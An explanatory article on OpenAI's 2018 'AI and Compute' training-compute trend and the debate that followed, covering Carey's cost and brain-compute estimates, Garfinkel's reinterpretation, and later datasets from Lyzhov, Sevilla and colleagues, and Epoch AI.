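# Responses to OpenAI's "AI and Compute" trend, 2018 to 2022

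## What did OpenAI measure in 2018, and what did it predict?

On 16 May 2018 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, published *AI and compute*, a blog post by two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated how much computation had gone into training some of the best-known AI systems since 2012, and found that for the largest training runs the amount had doubled every 3.4 months. The post had one main chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Within six weeks a co-founder of OpenAI had cited the result to the US Congress, and for the next four years other researchers argued over how long such growth could last and whether it brought human-level AI closer.

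The systems on the chart are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A computer trains one by repeatedly running examples through it, measuring the errors and adjusting the numbers slightly. These steps consist of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. *Training compute* is the number of FLOPs in the final run that trains a model.

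Because the totals are so large, OpenAI measured them in *petaflop/s-days*. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations, which OpenAI rounds to 10^20. Like the kilowatt-hour, the unit multiplies a rate by a time, so a machine running at half a petaflop per second performs one petaflop/s-day of computation in two days.

*Doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If it is d months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. A doubling time of 3.4 months means growing by a factor of about 11.5 a year, which the post rounds to 10. The usual comparison is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a factor of about 1.4 a year.

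Amodei and Hernandez named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI progress. They measured compute because, unlike the other two, it is easy to quantify. They chose the compute used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre, because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

### The sample

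OpenAI charted systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail to estimate that compute. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which used a much larger sample, puts the number of systems in OpenAI's chart at fifteen. The earliest include AlexNet, the 2012 network that made neural networks the standard tool for recognising images. The latest are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs that DeepMind announced in late 2017. Those in between include systems for speech, translation and video games.

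The sample was not random, and the second condition was applied loosely. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned Atari games, came out a year after AlexNet and used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 200 times less. The 3.4-month trend also describes the top of the range, so it is a poor guide to typical research. In an appendix, Amodei and Hernandez listed influential results that needed only modest compute. One was *Attention Is All You Need*, the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind later language models. It used 0.089 petaflop/s-days, a little less than a leading image network had used in 2014.

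### Two ways of counting

For most of the papers Amodei and Hernandez counted operations directly. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million images and went through the whole set 90 times. Each image took about 0.75 billion paired additions and multiplications. Since the post counts an addition and a multiplication separately, that figure doubles. It then triples, because after each forward pass through the network comes a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the numbers and costs about twice as much. So:

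1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10^17 operations ≈ 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

(The inputs as printed actually multiply out to 4.9 × 10^17, or 0.0056. The difference is presumably rounding.)

Where a paper gave too little detail for this, they worked from chip time. AlexNet's creators reported that training took five to six days on two GTX 580s, a graphics processor (GPU) that people bought for video games. Each could in theory perform 1.58 trillion operations per second, or 0.00158 petaflops. Chips rarely reach their theoretical speed, so OpenAI assumed from its own experience that GPUs managed 33% of it:

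2 chips × 0.00158 petaflops × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The two estimates for AlexNet differ by about 7%. The post includes both estimates for four other systems, and the two differ by at most a factor of about 1.4.

| System | Task | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | labelling images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
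| VGG | labelling images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing other networks | 22 | 31 |

Some entries needed more guesswork. For Google's translation system, Amodei and Hernandez started from a published run and multiplied its compute by about 32 to allow for a production version that trained on far more data but went through it only once. This raised the estimate from roughly 2.5 petaflop/s-days to 79. In most cases, though, they checked their figures with the people who had built the systems, and they aimed to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3.

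That is precise enough to estimate the doubling time, which depends more on the choice of systems. An error of a factor of 3 at one end of the chart equals about 1.6 doublings. The total rise was 18 doublings, so such an error would move the doubling time to between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

### Eighteen doublings in five years

The post's headline figure was a 300,000-fold increase in training compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), one of the first responses, puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. Dividing that by AlexNet's 0.0058 gives about 320,000, which is consistent with the post's figure.

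A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings (log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2). At 3.4 months each, these take 62 months, or a little over five years, which is roughly the time between AlexNet in autumn 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. The result does not depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. Between AlexNet and Neural Architecture Search, which appeared in late 2016, compute rose some 4,000- to 5,000-fold, or about 12 doublings in four years, one every four months.

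People who repeated the figure were often careless about the period. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI staff described a 300,000-fold rise in six years, and a journalist later gave the period as seven years. The same rise over seven years would mean a doubling time of about 4.6 months.

Early sources also differ from later ones because OpenAI changed the post's figures after publication. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months and compared it with an 18-month Moore's law, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase. OpenAI later changed these figures to 3.4 months, two years and 7-fold. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), dated the day after the post, preserves the original wording. Carey and others writing in 2018 also give 3.5 months, and OpenAI's written testimony to Congress that year uses the 18-month Moore's law. The change probably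 came in the second half of 2019, since Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, still used the 18-month and 12-fold figures as OpenAI's policy director that June, and the new ones were in the press by November.

The first of these corrections is tiny. The caption of the original chart already gave the fitted doubling time as 3.43 months, which rounds to 3.4, and over five years the difference between 3.4 and 3.5 months changes total growth by a factor of 1.4. The second correction widens the gap between the trend and ordinary chip progress. Responses that cite a doubling time of 3.5 months refer to the same trend.

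### Where the growth came from

OpenAI named better chips as a partial cause. GPUs, and later TPUs, the chips Google built for neural networks, performed more operations per second for a given price. The main causes were that researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and their employers were willing to pay for them.

The worked examples in the post support this. Training Xception, an image network from 2016, took about 880 times as much compute as training AlexNet, by the chip-time method. Xception used 30 times as many chips (60 compared with 2), which were 5.4 times as fast and ran 5.5 times as long (30 days compared with 5.5). Chip speed was the smallest of the three factors, and using more chips for longer costs money directly.

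Using many chips at once was also a technical problem, and Amodei and Hernandez divided the period by how far researchers had solved it. Before 2012, few people trained neural networks on GPUs. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100, but the standard method, in which each chip works on a different share of the examples, gave diminishing returns as the number grew. In 2016 and 2017, several new approaches let researchers use more chips, at least for some applications. Researchers learned to train on much bigger batches of examples. They also adopted methods made up of many separate jobs, such as testing thousands of network designs, or having a program play itself at Go and learn from the games.

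### The forecast

The post's forecast is more careful than many later summaries of it. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that, with enough economic incentive, training runs could become even more parallel and continue the trend for "several more years", but they gave no end date. They expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a run and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. They concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This forecast is hard to prove wrong because it only warns against ruling out continued growth.

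OpenAI gave several reasons for its forecast. Start-ups were designing chips specifically for AI, and some promised large gains within a year or two. The new methods of parallel training could in principle be combined, multiplying their gains. Spending also seemed to have room to grow. The hardware used for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Most neural-network computation still went to *inference*, which means running finished models, so companies could move some of those chips to training or afford much larger fleets. The post does not estimate how soon spending would reach its limit if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months. Carey disputed the forecast on grounds of cost two months later.

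By then OpenAI had made a stronger prediction in public. Greg Brockman, its co-founder and chief technology officer, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 26 June 2018 that OpenAI expected the growth to continue "for the next five years using only today's proven hardware technologies". He compared the growth to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years after five more years. Going from 800 to 100 million in five years takes about 17 doublings, or one every three and a half months, so Brockman was describing the trend continuing at its full rate until 2023.

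Brockman's prepared statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, is less definite than his spoken forecast. He wrote that OpenAI expected the trend to continue, and mentioned more than 45 start-ups working on AI hardware. But for the next five years he claimed only that current technology allowed "substantial increases in compute each year", which would be true even if growth were far slower than the trend. Anyone scoring OpenAI's forecast has to choose among three versions, and only the spoken one is specific enough to be clearly proved wrong.

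Amodei and Hernandez argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use at once, so their policy advice did not depend on the trend lasting. Brockman built on this advice in Congress, urging governments to invest in measuring how fast the field was moving. He said they could use the shared measurements as a first step towards international coordination.

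### The addendum on 1959 to 2012

In November 2019 OpenAI extended the chart back to 1959. Sevilla and colleagues credit this work to Girish Sastry and others, and count ten papers from before 2012. The extended chart begins with the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and includes systems that learned to pronounce English, steer a vehicle and play backgammon. The researchers used the same methods as before and rebuilt some of the old models to count their operations. Early papers often left out details of the computers used, so OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in these estimates.

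The compute used for the older results doubled about every two years, in step with Moore's law, until faster growth began around 2012. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years, followed by 18 in five. AI's booms and "winters", when funding dried up, are barely visible in the compute figures. One reason may be that the chart covers only systems that learn and leaves out expert systems, the programs of hand-written rules that OpenAI acknowledges drew much of the investment in those decades.

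OpenAI attributed the two-year pace to limits on how much compute those projects could use and to how much anyone was willing to spend. It also drew a new policy conclusion, that governments should consider giving academic researchers more money because some kinds of AI research were becoming expensive. Clark had asked Congress for the same thing in June.

OpenAI was now "very uncertain" about the future, though it still found it difficult to be confident that the rapid growth would stop. It had added no evidence about whether it would. In *The computing power needed to train AI is now rising seven times*, an article for *MIT Technology Review*, Hao (2019) noticed that the updated chart left out the best-known recent systems: Google's language model BERT, OpenAI's own GPT-2, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's player of the video game StarCraft II. The accompanying text described a modern era from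 2012 "to now", but the newest system on the chart was still AlphaZero, from December 2017.

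## How long could the trend last, and did it bring human-level AI closer?

OpenAI gave no end date for the trend and did not say what continuing it would cost. Ryan Carey, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to estimate both in July 2018. To do this, Carey needed to know the cost of the largest training run so far, how fast that cost was rising, and the most that anyone would pay.

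### When would the money run out?

Carey put the starting cost at $10 million, a rough figure for AlphaGo Zero that included the experiments leading up to the final run. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said the hardware cost up to $35 million, but other projects shared it. At Google's public prices for its TPU chips, the final run alone would also have cost $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's own costs were about a tenth of its public prices, which gives roughly $3 million for the run and $3–10 million for the whole experiment.

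The cost of a training run rises more slowly than its compute because chips get cheaper. OpenAI gave a doubling time of 3.5 months at the time, which meant that compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years. Price-performance, or computation per dollar, had improved tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but the recent rate was closer to tenfold every 12 years. Using these two rates as a range, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

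Carey capped what a company could spend on one AI experiment at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in 2017. He capped US government spending at 1% of GDP, or $200 billion. His precedent was the Manhattan Project, whose total cost over three years was nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945.

Getting from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold rises, and getting to $200 billion takes 4.3. Carey therefore estimated that the trend could last about 3.5 to 4.5 years for a company and 5 to 6 years for the government. He also considered the possibility that specialised chips would make computation 1,000 times cheaper, beyond the usual improvement. That would allow three more tenfold rises, or another 3 to 4 years, which gave him an overall range of 3.5 to 10 years. The trend could last much longer than a decade only if the economy itself grew tenfold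 or more every year.

These are upper bounds. Growth could stop much earlier if, say, AI research turned out to be less profitable than companies hoped.

### A slip in the arithmetic

There is a mistake in one of Carey's footnotes. To find how fast cost grows, you take the number of tenfold rises in compute per year and subtract the number of tenfold improvements in price-performance per year:

1/0.97 − 1/12 ≈ 0.95 tenfold rises a year, or one every 1.05 years

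1/0.97 − 1/4 ≈ 0.78 tenfold rises a year, or one every 1.28 years

Carey subtracted from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold rise, when he should have subtracted from 1/0.97, the number of tenfold rises per year. This gave him 1.13 and 1.39 years. The error is small because 0.97 and 1/0.97 are nearly equal. The last column below extends the trend from AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days to the corrected limit.

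| Who pays | Ceiling | Carey's limit (years) | Corrected limit (years) | Compute reached (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 | 3.5–4.2 | 7–42 million |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 | 4.5–5.5 | 89–880 million |
| US government, with chips 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 | 7.7–9.3 | 1.6 × 10^11 – 8 × 10^12 |

Carey's conclusion holds after the correction, and it would hold even if his inputs were much further off. If AlphaGo Zero cost $3 million or $30 million, the trend's estimated end shifts by only six to eight months. Raising his spending ceilings also makes little difference, because costs rise nearly tenfold a year. AI capital spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If a company had put that whole sum into a single run, the trend would have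 lasted only about two years longer than it could at $20 billion.

The starting date matters about as much as any of the dollar figures. AlphaGo Zero appeared nine months before Carey's post, and depending on which date the count starts from, companies would have had to drop out somewhere between spring 2021 and autumn 2022.

### The price of Brockman's forecast

Greg Brockman told Congress that the growth would continue for five more years on proven hardware. Carey called this forecast bold because, by his figures, private companies would already have fallen behind the trend by then, and the government could have kept up for at most another year.

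The corrected figures imply that the largest experiment would cost between $80 billion and $550 billion after five years. To bring that down to $20 billion, chips would have to become 4 to 28 times cheaper than the usual improvement would make them. Brockman expected a wave of better chips from start-ups, and a gain of that size from specialised hardware was not absurd, but he gave Congress no estimate of the gain or the cost.

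The largest known training runs at Brockman's deadline were at least 200 times smaller than the forecast implied. Five more years of growth from AlphaGo Zero's level would have meant a run of about 2 × 10^28 operations by mid-2023. The research group Epoch AI's database of AI models lists none above 10^26 operations until Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

### How much compute would human-level AI need?

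Brockman had used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might come sooner than people expected. At the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, he spoke of compute growing by about ten orders of magnitude over the decade and said OpenAI could not rule out that this would be enough for AGI. Timothy Persons of the Government Accountability Office, which had just reported on AI, replied that many experts were mildly sceptical. He said human intelligence is hard to imitate when nobody has really defined it. Brockman wrote in his statement that it was "unwise to be too confident in either direction".

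Neither man told Congress how much compute might be enough for human-level AI. Carey tried to estimate the amount by comparing the trend with the compute needed to simulate a brain.

His main yardstick was a human childhood. AI Impacts had collected estimates of the computing speed needed to simulate a brain, and their median was 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops. Eighteen years is 6,570 days, so simulating a brain for a whole childhood would take

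1,000 petaflops × 6,570 days ≈ 6.6 million petaflop/s-days

which Carey rounds to 7 million. The trend would get there in a little over 3.4 years. After the correction, the earliest date at which a company runs out of money is just under 3.5 years, so on the median estimate the childhood milestone was barely within reach.

The estimates vary widely around the median. The lowest, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, was 3 × 10^13 operations per second, and a childhood at that speed takes 200 petaflop/s-days. The highest, for a simulation that includes the brain's chemistry, was 10^25 operations per second, and a childhood at that speed takes 7 × 10^13 petaflop/s-days. Carey thought the trend would end before reaching the highest estimate, and the correction makes this clearer, because even the most generous limit in the table falls short by a factor of eight.

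(There is a second slip here. Carey says that the median matches a simulation using the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a standard description of how a nerve cell fires. But his inputs, 10^11 neurons at 1.2 million operations per second each, multiply to 1.2 × 10^17, about an eighth of the median. On those inputs such a simulation would have come within reach about eleven months sooner.)

Carey makes a conditional claim about what would follow from passing the milestone. If an AI's learning algorithm used compute and data as efficiently as a human's, and the AI had similar built-in knowledge and similar data to learn from, then with enough compute to simulate a brain for eighteen years it should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old can. This is plausible, but nearly all of the difficulty is in meeting those conditions. AlphaGo Zero had already used nine times more compute than Moravec's figure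 requires, and it could only play Go.

Carey added a milestone to account for how slowly AI systems learn. AlphaGo Zero needed about 2.5 million games to become superhuman. At an hour a game, that is 285 years of continuous play, which he rounds to 300. Running a simulated brain for that long takes about 100 million petaflop/s-days at the median estimate, and the trend would take another 14 months to reach that amount. A company could almost afford this on Carey's original figures, but on the corrected ones it could afford at most 42 million petaflop/s-days, so reaching the milestone would take government funding or much cheaper chips.

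Carey was unsure whether AGI would be easier or harder than this. General intelligence presumably takes more examples to learn than Go does. But the original AlphaGo, which studied human games, needed about a tenth as many examples as AlphaGo Zero, which started from nothing. A brain simulation may also spend much of its computation on biological detail that has nothing to do with thinking. Estimates that try to count only the useful computation tend to be lower. Ray Kurzweil's, for example, is 10^16 operations per second, which lowers both milestones by a factor of 100.

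Carey's last milestone was the evolution of nervous systems. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had considered simulating 10^25 neurons, a deliberately high estimate for all the animals alive at one time, for a billion years. At between 1 and 10^10 operations per neuron per second, this would take at least 4 × 10^21 petaflop/s-days, hundreds of millions of times more than any limit in the table. Carey thought that much compute was many decades away and more than AGI would need, because human researchers could supply most of the learning algorithm instead of leaving a computer to discover it all by blind search.

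The trend ended before it reached even the childhood milestone, which Carey's extrapolation had put at about the start of 2022. The median estimate for that milestone is 5.7 × 10^26 operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26.

### Garfinkel's opposite reading

Ben Garfinkel, a colleague of Carey's, argued in the post *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (final version February 2019) that OpenAI's chart could just as easily be a reason for pessimism about AI progress. He accepted that the growth would soon run into limits, but his main argument was that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, they had been overestimating how much progress each increase in compute produced.

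OpenAI showed that compute doubled 18 times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. Someone who assumed that compute was following Moore's law would have attributed the same progress to about 3 doublings, and so would have overestimated how much AI advanced with each doubling by a factor of six.

Under Carey's limits, a company could afford 12 to 14 more doublings of compute. At the same rate of return, these would bring somewhat less progress than the step from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. After that, compute could grow only about as fast as chips improve. At the pace of Moore's law, progress would fall to roughly a sixth of its former speed. Unless something major changed, Garfinkel expected AI progress to slow fairly soon and that we would be "underwhelmed" by how far it had got.

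Garfinkel considered this something like the default reading, because people read similar figures in other fields the same way. Drug companies talk of "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards), the pattern in which research spending has grown exponentially and the tools have become far more powerful, yet new drugs arrive at much the same rate as before. Economists have found similar patterns in agriculture and chip-making. People in these fields don't generally take rising spending as a sign that a breakthrough is near. Garfinkel says that anyone who wants to treat AI differently should explain why.

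He added that the chart covers only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on how much compute a typical talented researcher can use, the chart has little bearing on the future either way.

One could resist the argument by questioning how well anyone could judge AI's capabilities in 2018. Suppose that capability is roughly compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. If you learn that compute is much higher than you thought, you can conclude either that the algorithms are worse than you thought, as Garfinkel in effect does, or that the systems are more capable than they look. The second conclusion is reasonable only to the extent that capability is hard to judge. In 2018 it was somewhat hard to judge, but not very, because the systems on OpenAI's chart had published results and experts had formed their views of AI progress by looking at them.

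### Could a threshold rescue the optimists?

Garfinkel conceded that there was a better argument for the optimistic side. If human-level AI needs some minimum amount of compute, as Carey's milestones suggest, then faster growth means reaching that threshold sooner, perhaps in five years instead of ten, however poor the returns look on the way. Anyone making this argument would have to estimate the threshold from evidence unrelated to current returns, show that compute will reach it before the growth stops, and show that enough compute would nearly suffice to train systems that can do much of what humans do. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all three convincingly.

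Judging by his own numbers, Carey seems to have been right to doubt it. The estimates for the brain differ by a factor of more than 10^11, or 38 doublings, which would take 11 years at the rate OpenAI found and 77 years at the pace of Moore's law. The trend would reach the median childhood estimate within weeks of the point where a company might run out of money. If the lowest estimate is right, AlphaGo Zero had already crossed the threshold without anything remarkable happening, so compute alone cannot have been enough.

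Even a convincing threshold argument would support the optimists less than it seems to, because it would bring human-level AI forward only in the scenarios where it was coming soon anyway. Garfinkel did not think the OpenAI data by itself should make anyone much more confident that they were in one of those scenarios.

How the data should change someone's forecast of human-level AI depends on how they made it. Someone who extrapolated from recent progress without knowing how much compute had gone into it should now expect human-level AI later. The forecast should move earlier for someone who expected human-level AI once computers matched the brain's computing power, as long as they think the growth in compute will last.

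### What Hernandez thought in 2020

Danny Hernandez, who produced the original analysis with Dario Amodei, discussed it in 2020 on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He gave no date for the end of the trend. He said many companies were trying to build AI chips and there was some chance that one would succeed. But he was not a hardware expert, and he thought Moore's law would matter more over 20 or 30 years.

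Hernandez called the trend "a modest update towards more progress" in AI, though he said this was not obvious. He agreed that if compute had been driving progress and stopped growing, progress would slow down. He still leaned towards more progress because of a version of the threshold argument. Human brains look to him much like chimpanzee brains with about four times the compute, so a modest increase can sometimes make an enormous difference. He admitted that people dispute this. Most fourfold increases also cannot make that much difference, since compute quadrupled nine times between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

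The interviewer, Arden Koehler, pointed out that none of this settled whether progress would be faster or slower. Hernandez accepted that there was no "definitive case" and said that people's prior beliefs mattered quite a bit.

By then Hernandez had also measured progress in algorithms. Over roughly the same period, better algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 25. He multiplied this by the 300,000-fold rise in compute to get an effective increase of 7.5 million times. He thought even this was too low, because it leaves out what researchers gain when a new method makes something possible for the first time.

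This result strengthens Garfinkel's argument about returns, since the same progress now took almost 23 effective doublings instead of 18. But improving algorithms does not require a budget that grows tenfold every year, so algorithms could keep improving after the money ran out. Garfinkel's slowdown would then be milder than compute alone suggests.

Hernandez also partly conceded that AI might fit the pattern of other sciences. He thought that if experts compared the best results of different years in pairs, he would be reasonably likely to find that major advances were arriving at a constant rate. Constant output from exponentially growing input is what worries people about drug research. He preferred to measure progress by economic value, which he thought was growing exponentially, and mentioned that private investment in AI start-ups had risen from about $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion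 in 2018. Koehler objected that investment is close to being an input, and Hernandez agreed.

Later figures count against Garfinkel's slowdown but do not settle his argument about returns. Epoch AI estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the rate OpenAI found, but capabilities have kept rising. On Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared. Whether 14 points is a good return on a fivefold increase depends on how much capability a point represents. Hernandez raised the same problem in 2020, when he said that claims of linear AI progress were hard to judge without clearly defined units.

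## Did training compute keep growing that fast after 2018?

Carey and Garfinkel argued about what would follow if the trend continued. In April 2021, nearly three years after OpenAI's post, Lyzhov's *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* checked whether it had.

Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's chart and searched for larger experiments but found none. The largest of the seven was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of Lyzhov's result, that was only 1.5 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. The ratio is 1.9 if AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days, the figure Carey used. Either way, the record less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the three years before.

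Lyzhov estimated that a run in April 2021 would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute to be on OpenAI's trend line. This is a lenient standard because the line passes well below AlphaGo Zero. Doubling AlphaGo Zero's compute every 3.4 months would have given nearly 3,000 times GPT-3's compute by that date.

One of the seven estimates was wrong. Lyzhov put DeepMind's AlphaStar at 2 × 10^23 operations, about level with AlphaGo Zero. A reader pointed to an older calculation that was 12 times higher, enough for the trend to have roughly continued. It assumed DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each. Lyzhov replied that the 14 days probably covered the whole league of agents, most of which were finished versions kept as opponents, and that DeepMind's later paper implied 12 agents training for 44 days. Another commenter noticed that Lyzhov had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which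 hold several chips, and gave 6 × 10^22 as the right figure. The correction didn't affect the conclusion, because AlphaStar set no record at either value.

A bigger weakness is that Lyzhov's result depends on two models, AlphaGo Zero at the start and GPT-3 at the end. If AlphaGo Zero used an unusual amount of compute for its time, growth after it will look misleadingly slow.

### A sample of 123 systems

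Sevilla and colleagues collected much more data, covering 123 systems published between 1952 and early 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results and improve on earlier work. It also had to be notable in some way, such as having over 1,000 citations, historical importance or an important use. Systems from 2020 onwards had little time to collect citations, so the researchers relied on their own judgement for those. They estimated compute using OpenAI's two methods.

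To measure growth, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date. The slope is the number of tenfold rises a year, and it converts to a doubling time like this:

doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / slope ≈ 3.6 / slope

A slope of 0.6, for example, means compute doubles every six months. They used a bootstrap to find out how much the result depended on which systems were in the sample. They redrew the sample 1,000 times, so that some systems appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the line each time. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors. The interval is the middle 95% of the results.

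| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | all | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | all | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| Sept 2012 – Feb 2022 | all | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |
| Sept 2012 – Dec 2017 | without large-scale | 24 | 4.5 | 3.2–7.8 |
| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | without large-scale | 47 | 4.2 | 3.1–6.0 |
| Sept 2015 – Dec 2017 | large-scale only | 7 | 3.0 | 2.1–3.5 |
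| Dec 2017 – Feb 2022 | large-scale only | 15 | 8.7 | 5.4–14.6 |

The first row covers the same period as OpenAI's chart, with twice as many systems, and largely confirms OpenAI's figure. *Large-scale* models are models that used far more compute than others of their time, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. In the paper's main fit, their compute doubled every 9.9 months between late 2015 and 2022.

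In the first three rows, growth over the whole period is slower than in either half because the trend steps down in the middle. The line fitted to the first half ends at about 10^21 operations, while the line fitted to the second half starts at about 5 × 10^19, some 20 times lower. Most of the apparent slowdown from 3.7 to 5.7 months comes from this step, and only some of it from slower growth afterwards.

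### One trend or two?

Sevilla and colleagues offered two explanations. Either there was a single trend, which slowed after 2017, or there were two, and OpenAI had mixed them. In the second explanation, training compute for ordinary systems grew at about the same rate throughout, while a few companies began much larger projects in late 2015. A line through both groups would be too steep, since the large projects all came near the end of OpenAI's period.

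They preferred the second explanation partly because it seemed to better predict what happened after 2017, whereas Lyzhov had found that a single trend did not continue. They also thought a sharp change in funding explained the large projects, although they said they could not confirm this without inside knowledge.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because splitting the data removes the slowdown for ordinary systems but leaves a large one for large-scale models, to which OpenAI's trend was supposed to apply. The compute of these models doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months after it. Someone who had separated the two groups at the end of 2017 and extended the large-scale trend would have made a worse forecast than OpenAI did.

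It is also doubtful that the large-scale models are a separate group. The researchers first picked them out by eye, then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice. They settled on requiring a model's compute, on a logarithmic scale, to be at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. They listed 13 systems that could reasonably go on either side. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 increases the group from 20 models to 32 but only changes the doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the growth rate is fairly robust to the choice of threshold.

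That does not show that the group is distinct from other systems. If compute followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, about 22% of systems would be above the 0.76 threshold. Between 2016 and 2022, the group includes 19 of 79 systems, or 24%. The rule would have produced a group of about this size even if no company had done anything special. Sevilla and colleagues were right to say that they were not confident in the distinction.

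### What AlphaGo does to the line

A single extreme point can make steady growth look like rapid growth followed by a slowdown. This could happen if the compute used in the largest training run grows tenfold every two years, doubling every 7.2 months, and one company then makes a run ten times larger than the trend predicts.

If that run is the last of five yearly points, the fitted slope rises from 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the doubling time falls to 5.2 months. If it is the first of the next five, the slope falls to 0.3 and the doubling time rises to 12 months. An analyst comparing the two periods would report a severe slowdown, although every other run was exactly on trend. If the analyst fits all nine years together, the extreme run is in the middle and does not affect the slope.

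AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, came at the end of OpenAI's chart, at the start of Lyzhov's comparison and early in the large-scale period. Among systems that set a new compute record between 2016 and 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 8.5 months with the two AlphaGo models and 7.5 months without them. (The first figure is given as one year in the paper's text, which does not match the fit.) Leaving the two out also raised the share of variation explained by the fitted line from 66% to 93%.

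The training compute of record-setting systems doubled every 7.2 months from 2009 to 2016, so growth among them hardly slowed afterward if AlphaGo is excluded. But the 7.2-month figure is too imprecise to show whether growth slowed, because it comes from seven systems and its interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months includes OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time.

Epoch AI, which Sevilla directs, did more to settle the question in May 2024, using 333 estimates for models since 2010, up from 98. It replaced the 2022 definition of large-scale models with a simpler category, frontier models, which ranked among the ten largest when they came out. It also left out the two AlphaGo models, which it said "single-handedly warp the trend". Most of their compute went into playing simulated games to produce training data, so they are not typical of modern AI.

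Even without the AlphaGo models, frontier growth slowed around 2018, to 4.2 times a year, which means doubling every 5.8 months. Including them makes the slowdown look larger, with growth of only 3.3 times a year after the break. Epoch AI cautions that the date and size of the break depend on choices in the analysis. Still, its result is closer to the explanation that Sevilla and colleagues had rejected, that a single frontier slowed.

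In the same analysis, training compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year once they had caught up with the frontier, around 2020. Language models had started well behind the game-playing systems, so their growth over the whole period was faster. Compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024. That is not far below OpenAI's 11.5, so someone could have believed that OpenAI's trend was still going.

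### Why growth may have slowed

Sevilla and colleagues suggested four possible causes. The first was the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when GPUs in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. The shortage may have delayed some projects, but it began too late to explain a slowdown around 2018.

The second was the engineering. A very large model does not fit on one chip, so a specialised team has to split its layers into groups and train them on many chips at once. Mistakes are also expensive to fix. After training GPT-3, OpenAI found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but it could not afford to train the model again. Epoch AI later suggested, similarly, that researchers could scale up quickly at first because early experiments were small compared with the hardware available, but that going much beyond 10^22 operations took large dedicated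 clusters and better chips. This explanation fits the timing best, though Epoch AI is not confident in it.

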